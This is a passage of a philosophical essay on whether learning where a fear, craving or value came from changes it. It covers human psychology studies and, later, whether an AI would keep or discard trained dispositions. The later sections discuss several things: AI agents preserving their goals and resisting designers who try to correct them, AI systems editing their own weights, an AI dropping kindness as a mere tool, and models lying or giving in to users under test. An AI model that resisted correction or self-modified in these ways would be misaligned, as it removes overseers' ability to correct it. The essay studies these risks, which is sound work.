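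Understanding also helps people find the cues that set off a drive. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior* describes how the 22 lessons in Brewer's app teach smokers to recognise what triggers their cravings and the ways they smoke automatically. Habit reversal training also starts by teaching people to notice when a tic is coming. Renewal is another reason to learn one's cues, since a person who knows where her fear or craving arises can practise there. But finding cues isn't enough. The Freedom From Smoking course also had smokers monitor their smoking and identify their triggers, and only 6% were abstinent at the last check.

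Hume would have had the most hope for understanding when it corrects a false belief. Someone who thinks her racing heart means she is about to die may be less frightened when a doctor explains what a panic attack is. In exposure therapy, a patient can test such a belief herself. She might predict that she will faint if she stays in the supermarket for twenty minutes, then stay that long to find out whether she does.

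The timing of the explanation may matter. If people learn most from surprise, as in Rescorla and Wagner's model, a therapist who persuades a patient before the exposure that she won't faint may lessen the surprise. Craske and colleagues (2014) therefore advise therapists to save such discussion until afterward. Their advice follows from the theory, and the evidence for it is limited, but it suggests that an accurate explanation could occasionally make a treatment less effective.

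Perhaps understanding helps most by keeping people practising. Exposure is unpleasant, and a patient has little reason to hold a spider or leave her hands unwashed unless she understands why it might help. Elwafi and colleagues found that smokers who did more mindfulness practice at home smoked less, although smokers more determined to quit may have both practised more and smoked less. In the 2014 trial, about two-thirds of the mindfulness group said they were still using the skills every week a year later.

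It may also help people to know that a fear can return after successful treatment. A woman who has been calm around spiders for months may panic when she finds one in a holiday cottage. If she knows about renewal, she is more likely to stay in the room and practise again than to conclude that the treatment failed.

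## Do people give up values when they learn where they came from?

Most people who seek treatment for a fear or an addiction want to be rid of it. But people also have drives they strongly want to keep, such as love for their children or a hatred of cruelty. These drives have causes too, and someone who learns the causes may wonder whether to go on trusting the drives.

### Wanting to want something

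The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this difference in a 1971 article on free will. He calls an ordinary desire, such as wanting a cigarette, a first-order desire, and a desire about a desire a second-order one. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, without intending to take the drug. Frankfurt uses "second-order volition" to mean wanting a particular desire to move you to act. The doctor doesn't want the craving to do that, so he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in its favour. Endorsing a drive is much the same as having such a volition.

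Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but would rather act on his desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted in Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's article). A willing addict is glad of his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever he could to get the craving back if he found himself abstaining. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

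All of these men could have equally strong cravings and know equally well how the drug produced them. Only the unwilling addict wants to be free of his craving, and he wanted that before he knew the cause.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should represent the whole person. Scanlon mentions another possibility, that a desire belongs to someone because of its role in her life or its connection to her other desires, whether or not she freely adopted it. This seems to better describe values people grew up with and never chose.

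### Loving a child after reading about evolution

Suppose a mother reads that natural selection explains her love for her son. People who looked after their children left more descendants than people who didn't, so most of us inherited the tendency. She will almost certainly go on loving him and wanting to love him. This is a guess, not a research finding, but evolutionary biologists understand the explanation and have no reputation for neglecting their children.

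A mother can fully accept that natural selection favoured parental love because it helped genes to spread, and still have no reason to stop loving her son. Her love never depended on believing it had a nobler cause, and she learns nothing bad about him or about what her love does to either of them. Nor does she discover a hidden motive, because the spread of genes explains why parental love evolved, while she herself wants her son to be happy.

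When she asks herself whether to keep her love for her son, she has to judge it by something she cares about, and his happiness is one of the things she cares about most. Using that standard can seem circular because it comes from the love she is judging, but any other standard she might use, such as her respect for the truth, also has causes. If having a cause were enough to disqualify a value, she would have nothing left to judge her love by, so she needs a reason to distrust this origin in particular.

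The willing addict could defend his craving in the same way, so approving of a drive doesn't make it a good one. The case against his craving is that the drug is wrecking his health or his family, and that would be true wherever the craving came from.

### When an origin counts against a belief

The philosopher G. A. Cohen kept a belief even though he was disturbed by how he had come to hold it. In 1961 he went to Oxford for graduate study instead of Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), Cohen admits that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there. This disturbed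 him because having studied at Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is sound. He saw a similar problem with political convictions. His own egalitarianism had an obvious source, since his parents had brought him up as a communist in Montreal.

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, give the general form of debunking arguments: if you learn that whatever produced your belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, you should abandon the belief. Their example is someone who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous and discovers that she has a virus that makes people think so. The discovery doesn't show her that sunlight is safe, and *Debunking Moral Beliefs* adds that the right response to such arguments is to withhold judgement rather than believe the opposite.

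In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) applied this kind of reasoning to values in general. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and Street asks how a realist can relate that influence to these independent truths about value.

A realist might answer that evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth. In a passage reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout, Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. Charles Darwin had suggested in 1871 that other conditions could have given us different values. He wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

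Alternatively, a realist might say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly good. Street thinks biology offers a better explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, and this would have happened whether or not caring for children is good in the realist's sense.

Street thinks we should give up realism and accept that what is valuable depends on what we value. On that view, evolution's influence on our values is no threat to them, because there is no independent truth about value that they could get wrong. She doesn't say that anyone should stop caring for their children. If the mother accepts Street's view, she will have a new theory about her love, but no reason to love her son less.

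The psychologist Joshua Greene challenges particular moral reactions. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley towards one person by pulling a switch. Greene traces much of the difference to an automatic emotional reaction against using physical force on someone.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that people often invent reasons for reactions like this afterwards. He describes an experiment in which shoppers said they had chosen a pair of tights for its knit or sheerness. All the pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer those on the right. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he concludes that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the view that only an action's results matter morally.

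Selim Berker objected to this line of argument in 2009. He argued that learning that physical force triggers the reaction discredits the reaction only if physical force makes no moral difference. That is itself a moral judgement, which brain scans cannot establish. Someone who thinks force does matter will conclude that her reaction is working properly.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. Reflection therefore doesn't always favour consequences over rules.

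### Origins that support a value

Learning where a belief came from can also strengthen it. If a man realises that he trusts his dentist because she has been right about his teeth for twenty years, he has more reason to trust her. Natural selection can produce trustworthy beliefs too. It probably gave us good eyesight because people who could see dangers such as cliff edges lived longer.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. If he is right, realists can resist Street's argument. But they still need to explain why recognising moral facts would have helped our ancestors more than just cooperating and caring for their children.

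David Enoch defends realism without supposing that our ancestors recognised any moral facts. If survival is generally good, evolution would have led people to roughly the right values anyway, by making them value what helped them survive. Critics rightly point out that he assumes one of the values in dispute, but it is hard to see how anyone could avoid this. A critic who refuses to make any moral assumptions can't argue that evolution has probably led us to the wrong values, because she has no idea what the right ones would be.

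### Losing a justification and keeping the drive

Suppose the debunkers are right that the mother has no justification for believing that her son's welfare matters independently of what anyone feels. If he runs towards the road, she will still run after him. Her love doesn't depend on that belief, so it is hard to see how losing the belief would weaken her love.

Philosophers who accept debunking arguments still have to work out what to do next. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* summarises a dissertation that develops such arguments over three chapters and then, in the last, discusses how people should deliberate if the arguments succeed.

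Richard Joyce, who thinks that evolution undermines the justification for moral beliefs, suggests that these beliefs help people resist temptation. A man who thinks he must not cheat on his wife would find it harder to talk himself into it than one who merely prefers not to. If Joyce is right, someone who stopped believing in morality might lose some control over her other desires while caring about people as much as before.

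The philosopher Joel Marks had long believed in morality but came to think that nothing is really right or wrong. In a 2011 essay for the *New York Times*, he wrote that he no longer called animal farming wrong but still strongly disliked it and was as committed as ever to ending it. However, he lost his belief in morality by thinking about God, not by learning where his values came from. He is also only one person, and people whose values collapsed might be less keen to write about it.

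### What people do with a debunking explanation

There is little experimental evidence. Plunkett and colleagues, who published five experiments in 2020, called the psychology of debunking arguments "almost entirely unexplored".

In the first experiment, 173 American adults read about a man called Michael, who has a brain scan while stating one of his beliefs, such as that there is a God or that killing an innocent person is wrong. Michael then learns that activity in the relevant part of his brain usually accompanies true beliefs, false beliefs, or just beliefs about that subject. Participants rated how this should affect his confidence in the belief, from −3 to 3.

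On average, they thought he should become more confident if the activity went with true beliefs (1.36) and less confident if it went with false ones (−0.40). Surprisingly, they also thought he should become more confident (0.83) when the explanation left out whether such beliefs tended to be true. For moral beliefs, they didn't think he should become less confident even if the activity went with false beliefs.

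Later experiments suggested that people treat a healthy brain as a reliable one. In the fourth experiment, 196 people read that Michael's belief in God was associated with a pattern of brain activity. Some read that the pattern reflected a brain system "doing what it evolved to do", and others that it reflected a defect. The first group thought he should become more confident in his belief (0.39), and the second group thought he should become less confident (−0.45). It made no difference whether the pattern was common or rare. These people seem to have found an evolutionary origin reassuring, whereas Street treats it as a reason for suspicion.

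The fifth experiment suggests that people may also reject an explanation they find unflattering. Atheists were more sceptical of a supposed discovery that linked atheism to abnormal brain activity than of one that linked it to normal activity. When the discovery concerned belief in God, they were more sceptical of the link to normal activity. Religious participants showed no significant difference in either case.

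None of this shows that a debunking explanation changes what people believe. Participants mostly judged how someone else should react. In the third experiment they also predicted their own reactions, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't measure participants' beliefs before and after an explanation, or their motivation to act on them. In two of the experiments, the researchers excluded about half of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but including them didn't change the main results.

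Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave 142 people from Harvard's pool of research volunteers a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, followed by a strong or weak argument that this was morally acceptable. Participants then gave their own moral judgement. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had extra time to think.

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger attempts to repeat this with Czech students. In the first, with 347 participants, neither the quality of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made a detectable difference. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues report in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování* that students who had time to think rated the siblings' behaviour an average of 2.37 after the strong argument and 2.23 after the weak one, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable)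 to 7. In the second attempt, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small effect, and extra time didn't increase it.

These experiments tested one emotionally charged subject, and they weren't designed to isolate the effect of learning where a judgement came from. But if a good argument barely moves people on this subject, a short account of why they feel as they do probably won't move them much either.

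Psychologists have used a story like this to argue that moral judgements can survive without reasons. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how Jonathan Haidt asked people why the siblings' behaviour was wrong and had an experimenter dismiss each reason they gave. Many still condemned it after they ran out of reasons. But *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports three later studies in which people tended not to believe that the siblings had done no harm. When the researchers took such beliefs into account, they found almost nobody whose judgement lacked a reason. People's disapproval may have depended all along on a belief that the experimenter had failed to change.

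### Analysing one's reasons

People also try to work out for themselves why they like what they like. This can change their preferences without improving them.

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". A randomly chosen group first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and picked one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

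Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) of those who had. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Their answers were combined into a score that averaged about 0 across both groups. Those who had analysed their reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26. The two groups had liked their posters about equally when they chose them.

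Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. Their ratings then followed the reasons they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. Once the posters were at home, the women presumably stopped analysing them and went back to their usual taste. Those who had analysed their reasons and chosen a humorous poster seemed the least satisfied, as this explanation predicts, but the researchers reached only six of them.

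Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had already found that students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with experts about which were best. The poster study is more convincing because it judged each woman's choice by her own later opinion, whereas people can reasonably disagree with experts about jam. Brandt's test is whether a desire changes under reflection, but such a change does not necessarily make the desire better.

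A poster matters much less than a value, and these women were guessing at their reasons, not learning about a cause from good evidence. Still, a similar mistake seems possible with values. A mother who listed her reasons for loving her son might write that he is funny and good at drawing, then notice that the boy next door is funnier and draws better. She would be wrong to conclude that she should love the other boy more, because her list doesn't capture why she loves her son.

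Women who had taken more art courses seemed less affected, perhaps because their opinions about art were more consistent. Values that someone has thought about for years may likewise be harder to disrupt this way. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes as analysing reasons does.

### When learning an origin seems to matter

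There is too little evidence to show how often people give up a value after learning its origin, but the arguments suggest they might when the value depends on a belief about that origin. For example, a man who fasts because he thinks God commanded it loses that reason to fast if he becomes convinced that a bishop made up the rule to save grain.

Learning where a value came from can also show a person that it conflicts with something else they value. Suppose a manager who tries to be fair has always distrusted applicants with a certain accent, and then realises that he picked this up from his father's contempt for immigrants. He will probably disown the distrust, because he now sees it as a prejudice. A man who admired his father's views could learn the same thing and be proud of the distrust. Even the fair manager may still feel it at the next interview, so he would be wise to have someone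 else interview the applicants too.

People most easily disown a drive they never endorsed. If our smoker learns how nicotine produced her craving, she won't want to defend it the way the mother would defend her love. But she hardly endorsed the craving before she learned this, so she has little endorsement to withdraw.

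## Would a reflective AI discard dispositions because it saw they were trained?

Some people expect that learning where its dispositions came from would matter much more to an advanced AI than it does to the mother who loves her son or the smoker who craves a cigarette. They hope it would see that its bad goals were accidents of training and correct them, or fear it would see that its kindness came from training and discard it.

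### The hopeful version and the fearful version

The hopeful version has five premises:

1. Training leaves an AI with some goals that its developers didn't intend.
2. A capable enough AI will find out that these goals were accidents of its training.
3. Once it knows this, it will want to be rid of them.
4. It will be able to get rid of them.
5. It will replace them with the goals its developers meant it to have.

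If all five are true, developers can afford some mistakes, because a capable AI will put them right.

The fearful version needs only four:

1. Training gives an AI dispositions such as kindness or obedience.
2. A capable enough AI will find out that it has them because training rewarded them.
3. Once it knows this, it will no longer want to keep them.
4. It will be able to get rid of them.

In that case, an AI that behaves well now might stop once it is capable enough to study itself.

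Both versions assume that an AI will turn against a disposition when it learns that training produced it. But training produced nearly all of the AI's dispositions, including the ones it uses to judge the others. If coming from training were enough to discredit a disposition, the AI in the hopeful version would lose its good goals along with its bad ones. In the fearful version, the AI would drop its kindness, but also any selfish aim that might have taken over.

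So each version needs a reason why the AI would reject some trained dispositions and keep others. In the hopeful version, the reason might be that the bad goals were accidents, but that matters only to an AI that cares what its developers intended. In the fearful version, the AI would need another goal that conflicts with its kindness or obedience.

### Why a smarter AI might keep a bad goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the book's online supplement, they expect a capable AI to understand what its developers wanted but not to care, because it will use its present preferences to decide which preferences to have in future.

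They point out that people do the same. Many people know that natural selection favoured whatever spread our genes, but hardly anyone responds by spending all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. We would rather love a few children. When people try to improve themselves, they judge the result by what they already care about, not by what evolution selected for.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast mistaken beliefs with unwanted goals. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because better predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change what it wants, because it can see that keeping this goal leads to giant cheesecakes.

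Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an older article by Yudkowsky, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he knows he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now. For the same reason, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about human happiness.

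In the supplement, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* also accepts that people sometimes become kinder as they learn more about themselves. But a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably just be more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness often wins in people because people already have some, and it competes with their spite. An AI's conflicts might be between much stranger drives, neither of which need involve kindness.

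I think this is a good objection to premises 3 and 5 of the hopeful version, but it leaves one way to rescue them. In the discussion below the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests building a system that is motivated to defer to what people would want after reflection. Such an AI would have a reason to correct an accident of training, like the man who learns that a bishop made up his reason for fasting. Its goal would depend on a belief about what people want, and information could change that belief.

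Yudkowsky doubts that this avoids the difficulty. The AI would have to learn from people's behaviour what they would want, and it might learn a rule that fits everything it has seen but fails badly in an unusual case. He may be right, but that is a different problem from an AI knowing its goal was a mistake and keeping it. The hopeful version could work for an AI that already cares about the right thing and is wrong about some of the details.

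Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people who hope to improve an AI by deceiving it. These people think that an AI with alien goals might rewrite itself to want a wonderful future for everyone if it wrongly believed that it already did. The deception resembles the false story about the room that worked on some of Schwarz and Clore's students. Yudkowsky and Soares think the deception would fail, because an AI clever enough to rebuild itself so thoroughly would probably notice it.

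### When an AI might strip out its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to keep its basic goals, but they think it might well discard some good impulses. Their main example is curiosity, which they regard as a rough substitute for working out how useful a piece of information would be. An AI with an impulse to explore might one day be able to make that calculation directly and conclude that it no longer needs the impulse. People could reason the same way, but most of us value curiosity for its own sake and wouldn't want to lose it.

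Understanding is only one of the things this story needs. The AI must also:

- have no attachment to the impulse
- have something better to put in its place
- be able to modify itself.

If any of these conditions is missing, the curiosity stays. An AI that was fond of its curiosity would keep it, as people do. If its calculations were slower or less reliable than the impulse, removing the impulse would make the AI worse at getting what it wants. And if it couldn't modify itself, it would stay curious even if it preferred not to be, just as a smoker can crave cigarettes while wishing not to.

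The AI drops its curiosity because it has worked out what curiosity does for it. It could do this while believing that a programmer had written the impulse in by hand, or without any idea where it came from. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about curiosity, their argument doesn't support the idea that an AI would discard a disposition because it saw that training had produced it.

They say that reflection could remove the beginnings of kindness too, and that early progress in making an AI humane could be "undone in an afternoon". But kindness is harder to replace. If an AI helps people because it cares what happens to them, calculation can show it better ways to help but can't replace the caring. If it is kind only because people then cooperate with it, it could replace its kindness with a calculation of when kindness is useful, and it would then be unkind whenever that was more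 useful.

An AI might also delete a weak kind impulse because its other goals outweigh it. In a comment on *Value systematization*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a reader imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill is never worth what he would lose, so he trains himself out of the urge to save himself the trouble of considering it. Deleting a kind impulse wouldn't change the AI's behaviour if its other goals would outweigh the impulse in every situation, but the AI might delete one that would have mattered in circumstances it hadn't foreseen.

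When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in 2025, they said AIs couldn't yet rebuild themselves because AIs understood their own weights no better than we understand our neurons. Fan and colleagues' model edited its weights and got somewhat better at mathematics, which suggests that this is beginning to change. But it is much easier to check whether a model has become more accurate at mathematics than whether an edit has removed one motive and left the others intact.

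### The case for stability

The best-known argument that an AI would protect its goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes an agent that loves books. If someone persuades it to make burning them its goal, its future self will work against what it now wants. So an agent that can foresee the effects of changing its goals will usually refuse to change them.

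Omohundro puts this in terms of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. He allows three exceptions, and learning where its goals came from isn't one of them. An agent could have a strange utility function that refers to itself, for example one that rewards the agent for having a different utility function stored inside it. It could delete part of its utility function to save memory, if it never expected to use that part. Or it could give itself a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from attacking.

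He also expects self-understanding to make an agent's goals more secure. A careless change to itself could spoil the agent's whole future, so it has good reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before changing anything. On this account, an AI that examined itself closely would be less likely to lose its trained goals by accident. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper he based the talk on, he calls such tendencies drives because they will appear unless designers counteract them.

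Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when this argument holds. Their agent can change its utility function whenever it acts. At each step, the utility function gives the situation a score *r* between 0 and 1, and the value of a future is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If the score is the same at every step, the total is *r*/(1 − γ).

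In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and its utility function rewards it for winning. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace this function with one that always gives a score of 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to average 0.6 per step if it goes on caring about chess. That future is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. If the agent uses the command, it will get a perfect score whatever it does, so it will neglect chess and average perhaps 0.1 by its old standard.

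| Type of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant: uses its present goal, but doesn't expect its play to change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic: uses its present goal and foresees that its play will get worse | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might replace its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that every realistic agent that starts out choosing the best actions will make only harmless changes to itself, meaning changes that leave it doing as well as before by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar but weaker conclusion, showing only that an agent could behave this way without losing anything.

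The calculation does not include where the goal came from. A realistic agent would keep its interest in chess whether that interest came from training, a programmer or a random number generator. The origin could matter only if the goal referred to it, for example, if the goal was to do what the agent's developers intended.

The proof therefore counts against both versions of the argument. A realistic agent wouldn't give up kindness if kindness was part of its original goal. It also wouldn't correct a bad goal, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist designers who tried to.

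It is much less clear whether the proof applies to real systems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some common learning methods don't meet its conditions. Some agents learn which actions have led to reward without modelling the future, so they don't judge future outcomes by their present goal. Others don't account for how changing themselves would affect what they do later. When an AI has learned its goal from data, the goal may happen to favour changing itself. A language model may not have a single utility function, in which case the proof can't be used to predict what the model would keep.

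Omohundro gives the example of an irrational agent who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere he likes better. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to get rid of such a loop, but it could do so by reversing any one of the three preferences. An AI with conflicting goals therefore can't preserve them all, and the wish to be consistent doesn't determine which one it should change.

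### The case for change

Ngo's post describes how conflicts of this kind might lead to large changes. He defines value systematization as coming to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, and compares it to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. A person may start with the same mix of moral feelings as everyone else and end up caring mainly about increasing welfare, which accounts for many of those feelings but not all.

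This can weaken a value without anyone setting out to remove it. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo thinks something similar could happen to an AI. If its values included forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, it might come to see both as ways of gaining influence. But the same process might lead an AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs to general benevolence.

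Ngo calls the idea very speculative, and one commenter asks why any agent would do this to itself. If an agent cares about three things for their own sake, discovering a simple formula that covers them gives it no reason to start caring about the formula. It might use the formula as a shortcut for making plans, but it would still check that the plans served those three things.

Ngo replies that values are often too vague to be preserved exactly. A person who believes in never lying may not have decided whether a misleading silence counts as lying, or what to do when honesty conflicts with loyalty. A broader principle could answer such questions, but it might also change what she means by honesty. The reply is convincing for unclear values but less so for clear ones. The commenter gives the example of someone who just wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. Learning what the gear does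 in the machine needn't change that wish.

Ngo sees limits to this process, since an agent has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values. He expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people about changing their values, because they have more room to store complicated ones. He also thinks much of the simplifying might happen during training, as the algorithm adjusts the weights, without the AI deciding anything. The result could also depend on chance. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their philosophy of life to a single thought they had at about age six and doubt they would have had it two days later.

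*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ordinary way an AI might come to question its goals. An AI trying to speed up part of a program might stop to ask whether anyone uses that part, find that hardly anyone does, and work on something else. Developers will want AIs to reconsider tasks like this, since an assistant that never does will waste a lot of time.

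An AI might also step back and ask the same question about its highest goals. That needn't matter if it gets the same answer each time, but if its preferences tend to shift when it thinks about them, it may come away with different priorities each time. Lucassen and colleagues therefore treat stepping back and unstable preferences as separate risk factors, and they describe their tests of both on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as very preliminary. In a forum post also called *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen distinguishes alignment that is meant to survive an AI's reflection on its values from alignment that isn't. Most current methods don't seem to be meant to survive it.

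An AI's values might also change through experience. In *Partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection*, a respondent to a 2026 forum poll imagines AIs that keep learning while they work throughout the economy. These AIs might often see people compromise a moral principle for profit and gradually learn to do the same. The respondent doubts that reflecting beforehand would prevent this. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the research on people, in which practice changes fears and habits more reliably than explanation does.

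Each of these accounts gives a different cause for the change: a conflict between values, a vague concept, a habit of reconsidering, or what happens at work. None of these causes requires the AI to know that its values came from training.

### Everyone's values came from somewhere

An AI might still find its origins troubling. The forum post *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* quotes Anthropic's model Claude answering a question about the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Claude said that its values seemed to match the document, but that it couldn't tell whether training had also produced its approval of those values.

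The author replied with compatibilism, the view that people can be free even though things outside their control made them who they are. The philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that nothing can control its own origin, and he concludes, unlike compatibilists, that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. The author thinks an agent can still be autonomous as long as its values are coherent, it endorses them on reflection, and they guide what it does. On this view, an AI whose values came from training is in much the same position as a person whose values came from evolution and upbringing. Claude agreed, but a chatbot's agreement with a friendly user is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

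This is a good answer to the thought that a value isn't really one's own if it came from outside, since no value could pass that test. The author also doubts that deliberate design threatens autonomy any more than natural selection does. I think design can raise an extra question, because a designer may have had purposes that the AI would object to. For example, a company might have trained a model to recommend the company's products while the model believed it was being impartial. Finding that out would matter to the model because it conflicted with something the model already cared about, as it did for the manager who realised where his distrust of an accent came from.

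Another problem with the compatibilist reply is that it gives a dangerous AI the same reason to keep its goals that it gives a kind AI to keep its kindness. Developers could train an AI to approve of whatever goals it has, and the AI that wants giant cheesecakes might have coherent values that it fully endorses.

### Testing the premises on people

The evidence about people bears on every premise. Training could easily leave an AI with goals nobody intended, much as the drug that was meant to help George move also made him want to gamble. Even a very clever AI might be wrong about why it has a goal, like Mazar and Wood's students, who blamed tiredness for coffee drinking that had at least as much to do with habit. Learning a goal's true origin may not make the AI want to be rid of it, because people seem to have reason to disown a value mainly when it depends on a belief about its origin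 or conflicts with something else they care about. Wanting to be rid of a drive often doesn't remove it, as many smokers find. An AI that rejected a goal also wouldn't necessarily adopt its developers' goals instead, just as people who understand natural selection don't make spreading their genes their purpose in life.

This weakens both versions of the argument, but only insofar as an AI would resemble a person, and an AI might differ in at least four ways.

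### How an AI's reflection would differ from ours

A person who disowns a craving still has to live with it, but an AI might be able to delete a disposition it disowned, or train a new version of itself without it. Most smokers who want to quit would presumably remove their cravings if they could do it by pressing a button. For an AI with that power, what it endorses would matter much more than it does for us. We would learn little about such an AI from the research on how cravings and fears outlast understanding, and more from the much more limited research on when people give up values.

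An AI that could edit itself might still do it badly. To remove a disposition, it would need to find the weights that produce it and change them without damaging anything else. It could also make a mistake that left it unable to recognize the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drug addiction, in which each step can leave a person less willing to turn back. It is easier for a model to rewrite the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models do this, and honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values they wrote down, though he measured the content of the instructions and not the models' behavior.

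A language model also uses the same network to reason about a disposition and to act on it. Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction suggests that these processes can operate separately in people, so a smoker can look at her craving almost as an outsider would. The separation may be much less clear in a model. Training that made it obedient may also have made it likely to find arguments for obedience convincing, in which case its approval would be poor evidence that the disposition deserved to stay. On the other hand, a model's reasoning might affect its dispositions more directly than ours can, since a woman who thinks through her fear of spiders can't rewire the system that makes her sweat.

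A person who has an insight in therapy usually remembers it the following week. An account of its own training might change a model's behaviour more than an insight changes a person's, but the effect ends with the conversation because the weights stay the same. The effect could outlast the conversation if the model could store its conclusions and read them again, or if developers trained it on its own reasoning. Ngo mentions that a model might reason about which values it should have so that training might write its conclusions into its weights.

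Finally, an AI may not be attached to its impulses the way people are. People can become fond of things they first valued only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times and, after moving to another city, feels a little sad that she will never take that road again. If nothing like this happens in an AI, it may regard its curiosity, and perhaps its kindness, as tools it can replace.

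An AI with no attachment to a disposition would still need a reason to discard it, and that reason would have to come from something it did care about. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the book, accepts that stranger motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but treats this as a separate concern from the book's central argument. An AI that cares about people would be hard to tell apart from one that finds kindness useful, because both would behave in much the same way for as long as kindness remained useful.

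## What happens when language models learn about their own dispositions?

An AI has to know it has a disposition before it can reject it for having come from training. Language models readily answer questions about how they would behave, but their training data includes a lot of text about AI assistants, so an accurate answer may come entirely from that text rather than from self-knowledge.

### Do models know how they behave?

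Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. They first measured how 12 models behaved on nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure, breaking rules and giving in to users. In one set, a model answered exam questions in various subjects, and when it was right, the user suggested a different answer. Blandfort and Pawar counted how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject. They then asked the model how often it would do so, and checked whether it expected to give in most in the subjects where it did.

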